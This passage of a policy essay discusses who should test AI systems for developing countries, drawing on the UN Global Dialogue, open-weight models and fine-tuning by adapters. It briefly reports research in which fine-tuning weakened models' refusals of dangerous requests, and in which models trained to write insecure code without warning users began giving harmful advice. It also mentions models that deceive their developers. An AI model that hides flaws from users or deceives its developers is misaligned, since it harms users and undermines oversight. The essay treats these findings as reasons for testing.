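Robert Opp, chief digital officer of the UN Development Programme, said that AI systems are already entering countries through procurement and vendors faster than institutions can adapt. El Salvador's vice president, Félix Ulloa, told the same session that every pupil in the country's state schools has an AI tutor from xAI, and that a telemedicine service using an AI platform had handled 1.6 million consultations in six months. A harmful error in one of every 1,000 consultations would affect up to 1,600 people. Ulloa did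 not describe any testing of either system, though officials may well have done some.

Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab called the missing skills an "oversight gap". She said that governments and funders underinvest in evaluation, procurement standards and incident reporting, and that the resulting harms reduce public trust and slow adoption. The claim about adoption is plausible, but she gave no figures for it.

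Large benchmarks and frontier testing do need infrastructure first, but a country that can use a chatbot can also test it. Egypt suggested the sensible compromise that donors design finance, training and access to markets as one package instead of funding them separately. Donors could include a test in each package, so that the money for a telemedicine service also pays people to check it.

#### Leave testing to suppliers and large institutes

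Frontier evaluation requires scarce specialists, privileged access to models and a lot of computing power. If 50 countries each built a small frontier laboratory, they would compete for the same few experts and mostly repeat one another's work. Some of that work is also dangerous to spread, because people who test whether a model can help make a weapon need to know which answers would help. A developer that finds a fault can also fix it for every customer at once.

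A UN panel member from Australia's national research agency, CSIRO, told the Dialogue that countries do not need to duplicate each other's evaluation infrastructure. They could share methods and results, as the International Network's members did in their joint tests. Leonardo Cervera Navas, a European Union official, pointed to aviation, where the same safety rules apply in Kabul and New York. An airline's home country rarely repeats all the design tests that the aircraft maker's regulator required.

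Importers have to trust developers, whose interests differ from theirs, because developers still do much of the testing themselves. Government institutes are more independent, but Tech Policy Press points out that their access to models depends on voluntary arrangements with the companies. The institutes may also not share their results. Under an American executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a frontier model before release. The order does not mention testing, and the process for choosing which models it covers is classified, as Tanner and colleagues explain. A health ministry in Zambia, for example, can't count on seeing anything the American government learns.

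Pakistan's delegate argued that a nation cannot trust AI systems it cannot assess, and that without help, developing countries would have to accept safety assurances they could not check. The delegate wanted shared tools and pooled expertise rather than a frontier laboratory in every capital.

Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, who co-chaired the safety session, raised a more fundamental objection. She said American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, so two countries accounted for 88%. "Concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence," she said. The countries and companies with the most computing power influence which risks testers measure, which languages they cover and whose certificates others accept.

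A division of labour would meet most of these concerns. A few large institutes could test frontier models for dangerous abilities and publish as much as they safely can. Other countries would need enough skill to question the results, repeat a small part of the work and test the products they buy. The CSIRO researcher's proposal allowed for this by including independent evaluators and evidence that each country would gather from local use.

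#### Test where people use the system

Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa argues in Tech Policy Press that a model can pass every frontier test and still cause harm in another country, because the people and institutions around it are different. Her examples include credit scoring that excludes informal workers and automated welfare decisions that nobody can appeal. She points out that many safety measures assume a working court, a free press or an effective data protection authority. A published risk report may embarrass a company in London into acting, but have no effect where nobody has the power to follow it up.

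Language is another reason to test locally, since the joint tests and Singapore's red-teaming challenges found gaps that nobody could have predicted from English results. A speaker from the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues added that developers cannot simply scale down a method designed for a large language, because small communities have different data and use technology differently. Local testing is a concern for rich countries too. Latvia, whose language has about two million speakers, asked for capacity building that would let every country take part in evaluation as an equal partner.

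Critics of this position can accept all of that and still object to the amount of work. With invented figures, suppose a government uses 20 AI systems in five languages, tests each with 200 prompts per language, and repeats the tests after four updates a year:

20 × 5 × 200 × 4 = 80,000 answers

At two minutes each, grading the answers would take about 2,700 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Most governments could afford that. It is harder to find doctors, teachers and lawyers who speak the right languages and have time to grade, and writing good prompts takes longer than grading answers.

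National tests can also become trade barriers. A representative of the Indian technology company Infosys told the Dialogue that his company had tried and failed to match different countries' rules with an AI model. Under an international standard, for example, "transparency" meant explaining a model's behaviour, but under European law it meant keeping logs and other evidence. If every small country demanded its own version, some suppliers would stay away. Bogantes Zamora warned against using respect for national context as an excuse for systems that cannot compare evidence.

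Neighbouring countries with a common language could share health prompts, but each would need its own questions about welfare law. Orembo recommends a regional institute under the African Union for this reason. A common report format would let ministries reuse each other's results even when they chose different prompts.

#### Whose safety agenda is it?

Several governments distrusted the safety standards because of who wrote them. Pakistan's delegate said that a small number of states and companies write the standards and export them to developing countries. Pakistan's technology minister wanted emerging economies to help design evaluation benchmarks and safety regimes, and called for an end to the "you decide, we receive" era. Bangladesh made a similar point. South Africa credited frameworks such as the European Union's AI Act with setting a shared baseline, but demanded rules that reflect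 developing countries' realities, according to Tech Policy Press.

An exporter can gain from a safety standard by choosing tests that its own products already pass, teaching foreign engineers on its own tools, or using safety as a reason to restrict access. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have required licences to export the parameters of the most powerful closed models. It exempted 18 allies, and Brookings noted that none was African. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply. The security concerns may have been genuine, but an African official could still conclude that "safety" meant other people deciding what Africa may use.

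A less suspicious version of the argument is about priorities. If a foreign trainer has five days and spends four of them on biological weapons and models that deceive their developers, participants may go home believing that a chatbot giving wrong drug doses is not a safety problem.

The best reply is that frontier risks are local risks too. A cyberattack or an engineered disease would cross borders, and poor countries would have less to defend themselves with. Tech Policy Press' *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* says that policymakers in Asia and the Pacific have hardly begun to discuss catastrophic risks, so the danger for them is hearing too little about frontier safety.

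Testing methods are also easier than priorities to separate from where they came from. Tomar and colleagues adapted an American bias test by adding caste, and kept most of the templates they checked. An engineer who learns from an American company how to run a fair test can use that skill to show that the company's product is unsafe.

Home governments have their own interests. Orembo's examples include a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot refuse, and governments usually run such schemes. If ministries alone define "local harms", they may leave out surveillance or unfair welfare decisions. Aneja therefore wants funders to support research groups, civil society and independent media as well as official training, since these groups could keep testing even when a minister would prefer they didn't.

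#### What the Dialogue settled

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance produced no agreement on who should test AI systems. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw emerging agreement that countries should build capacity, not just access. That summary lists infrastructure, data, skills and "technical and institutional capacity", which could include testing if a funder chose to include it. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* states more clearly than that summary or resolution 78/311 that developing countries need help with evaluations, procurement standards and incident reporting. However, the statement is a single sentence in a news article and does not commit anyone to funding that help.

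Costa Rica made the most practical proposal. Before the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, countries would work on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and multilingual evaluation methods. Each country could adopt them at a pace that suited its institutions. Trainers could start using the list at once, because the documents and methods would make good course material.

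The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched a new initiative in Geneva that invites organisations worldwide to pool benchmarks and evaluation skills. Whether it makes developing countries more independent will depend on whether they help choose the tests or only run them.

### Why open-weight models change who is responsible

With an open-weight model, the user's version may differ from the supplier's, although the debate about suppliers assumes they are the same. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a difficult choice for many countries between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. In Geneva, representatives of Bangladesh, Ireland and Pakistan spoke in favour of open models, which they associated with lower costs, local languages and sovereignty.

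Chinese open-weight models spread quickly in 2025 and 2026, and DeepSeek's seem to have been unusually popular in parts of Africa. Popularity figures should be interpreted carefully, because most DeepSeek users only use its app and don't modify the model. A smaller group are adapters, developers who download a model that someone else trained and modify it.

An adapter often uses fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. This changes the same parameters that the original developer's safety training relies on, so it can weaken that training as a side effect. Researchers have repeatedly found that models may refuse fewer dangerous requests after fine-tuning, even when every new example was harmless. In 2025 researchers trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and some of those models began to give harmful advice on unrelated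 subjects. Adapters can reduce the effect by including safety examples, but its size varies with the model, the examples and the method, so they need to test each case to know how large it is.

Suppose that the company behind the invented clinic's chatbot fine-tunes an open-weight model on Swahili conversations about health, compresses it to fit on one cheap graphics processor, and removes a filter that kept blocking questions about contraception. Each decision is reasonable, but the original developer's safety report, even if it is accurate, now describes a different system from the one in the chatbot.

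The company can measure the difference by sending the same 500 dangerous requests to the original and the adapted versions. Suppose the original gives 10 unsafe answers (2%) and the adapted version gives 35 (7%). Five requests defeat both versions, 5 defeat only the original and 30 defeat only the adapted one. If the changes had made no difference to safety, each of the 35 requests on which the versions disagree would have been equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 5 would be

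2 × [C(35,0) + C(35,1) + … + C(35,5)] / 2³⁵ ≈ 0.00002

where C(35,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* requests out of 35. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation. The company could then restore the filter, allow questions about contraception and run the test again.

This takes little computing. At five seconds an answer, both versions together would need about 83 minutes. Brookings cites a survey of African data scientists in which only 4% paid for cloud graphics processors, and most of those could afford only about two hours a day on an older one. Another 1% had processors on site. The other 95% relied on ordinary laptops or restricted free services, so they might need a smaller model or more time. Grading 1,000 answers at two minutes each would take about 33 hours, so the human work is again the larger burden.

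Laws can fail to cover adapters, the companies that modify existing models. European Union guidelines from 2025 treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing that trained the original. Fine-tuning that damages a model's safeguards can use a tiny fraction of that. Separate European rules on high-risk systems may cover the finished product, but Tanner and colleagues report that the EU has postponed them by 16 months. A developing country that copied the one-third threshold would exempt nearly all its own adapters.

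A better rule would make anyone who changes a model responsible for testing the effects of the change. The original developer would still be responsible for earlier faults. A small company would not have to repeat every frontier test. Translating menus for a tourism chatbot is unlikely to create a biological weapons risk, but training a model on laboratory manuals might.

In Geneva, Peru and Egypt both recognised that open models create work for those who receive them. Peru warned that without stronger institutions, open models could turn a gap in access into a gap in use. Egypt said that support for open models should come with the skills to use them and safeguards designed from the start.

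### What deployers, adapters and developers need to learn

The three roles call for different lessons, although one person in a small organisation may have all of them.

| | Deployer | Adapter | Developer of a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A clinic or ministry | A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model | A laboratory that trains a model from the beginning |
| Model evaluation | Test the finished product in users' languages and question the supplier's results | Compare versions before and after each change, and repeat the original developer's relevant tests | Design tests for dangerous abilities and set limits before release |
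| Red teaming | Try the mistakes and misuse that staff or the public are likely to attempt | Attack whatever changed, such as a new tool or a missing filter | Bring in specialists to look for severe misuse |
| Incident reporting | Collect reports from users and send them to the supplier and regulator | Find out whether the fault came from the original model, the changes or the customer's setup, and warn other customers | Investigate faults in the model and warn everyone who may be using it |

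Most people on the courses for officials will deploy AI systems or buy them for deployers. For a hospital manager, a lesson on reading a supplier's test report would be far more useful than a detailed one on frontier thresholds.

Adapters, who fine-tune existing models, are easy to overlook because many of them learn fine-tuning as a deployment skill. A fine-tuning course turns them into developers, though they may not realise it. Organisers could correct this with a half-day exercise in which each trainee chooses 100 prompts, runs them on the model before and after fine-tuning, and writes a one-page note for customers. The note would name the original model and version, describe the new training data, list any filters the trainee removed, give both sets of results and state which languages nobody had tested. The exercise would show trainees that fine-tuning can make a model better at Swahili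 but worse at refusing dangerous requests.

Few developing countries will train frontier models soon, so few people need the full set of developers' skills. India, China and some others already do, and smaller national models can also have a wide influence. Egypt has released an Arabic model called Karnak, and its representative in Geneva said the model's uses include a legal assistant, a language tutor and health care tools. If a model like this has a fault that the application teams do not catch, the same fault can reach courts, classrooms and clinics. The habits of the few people who test each new version will therefore affect a very large number of users.
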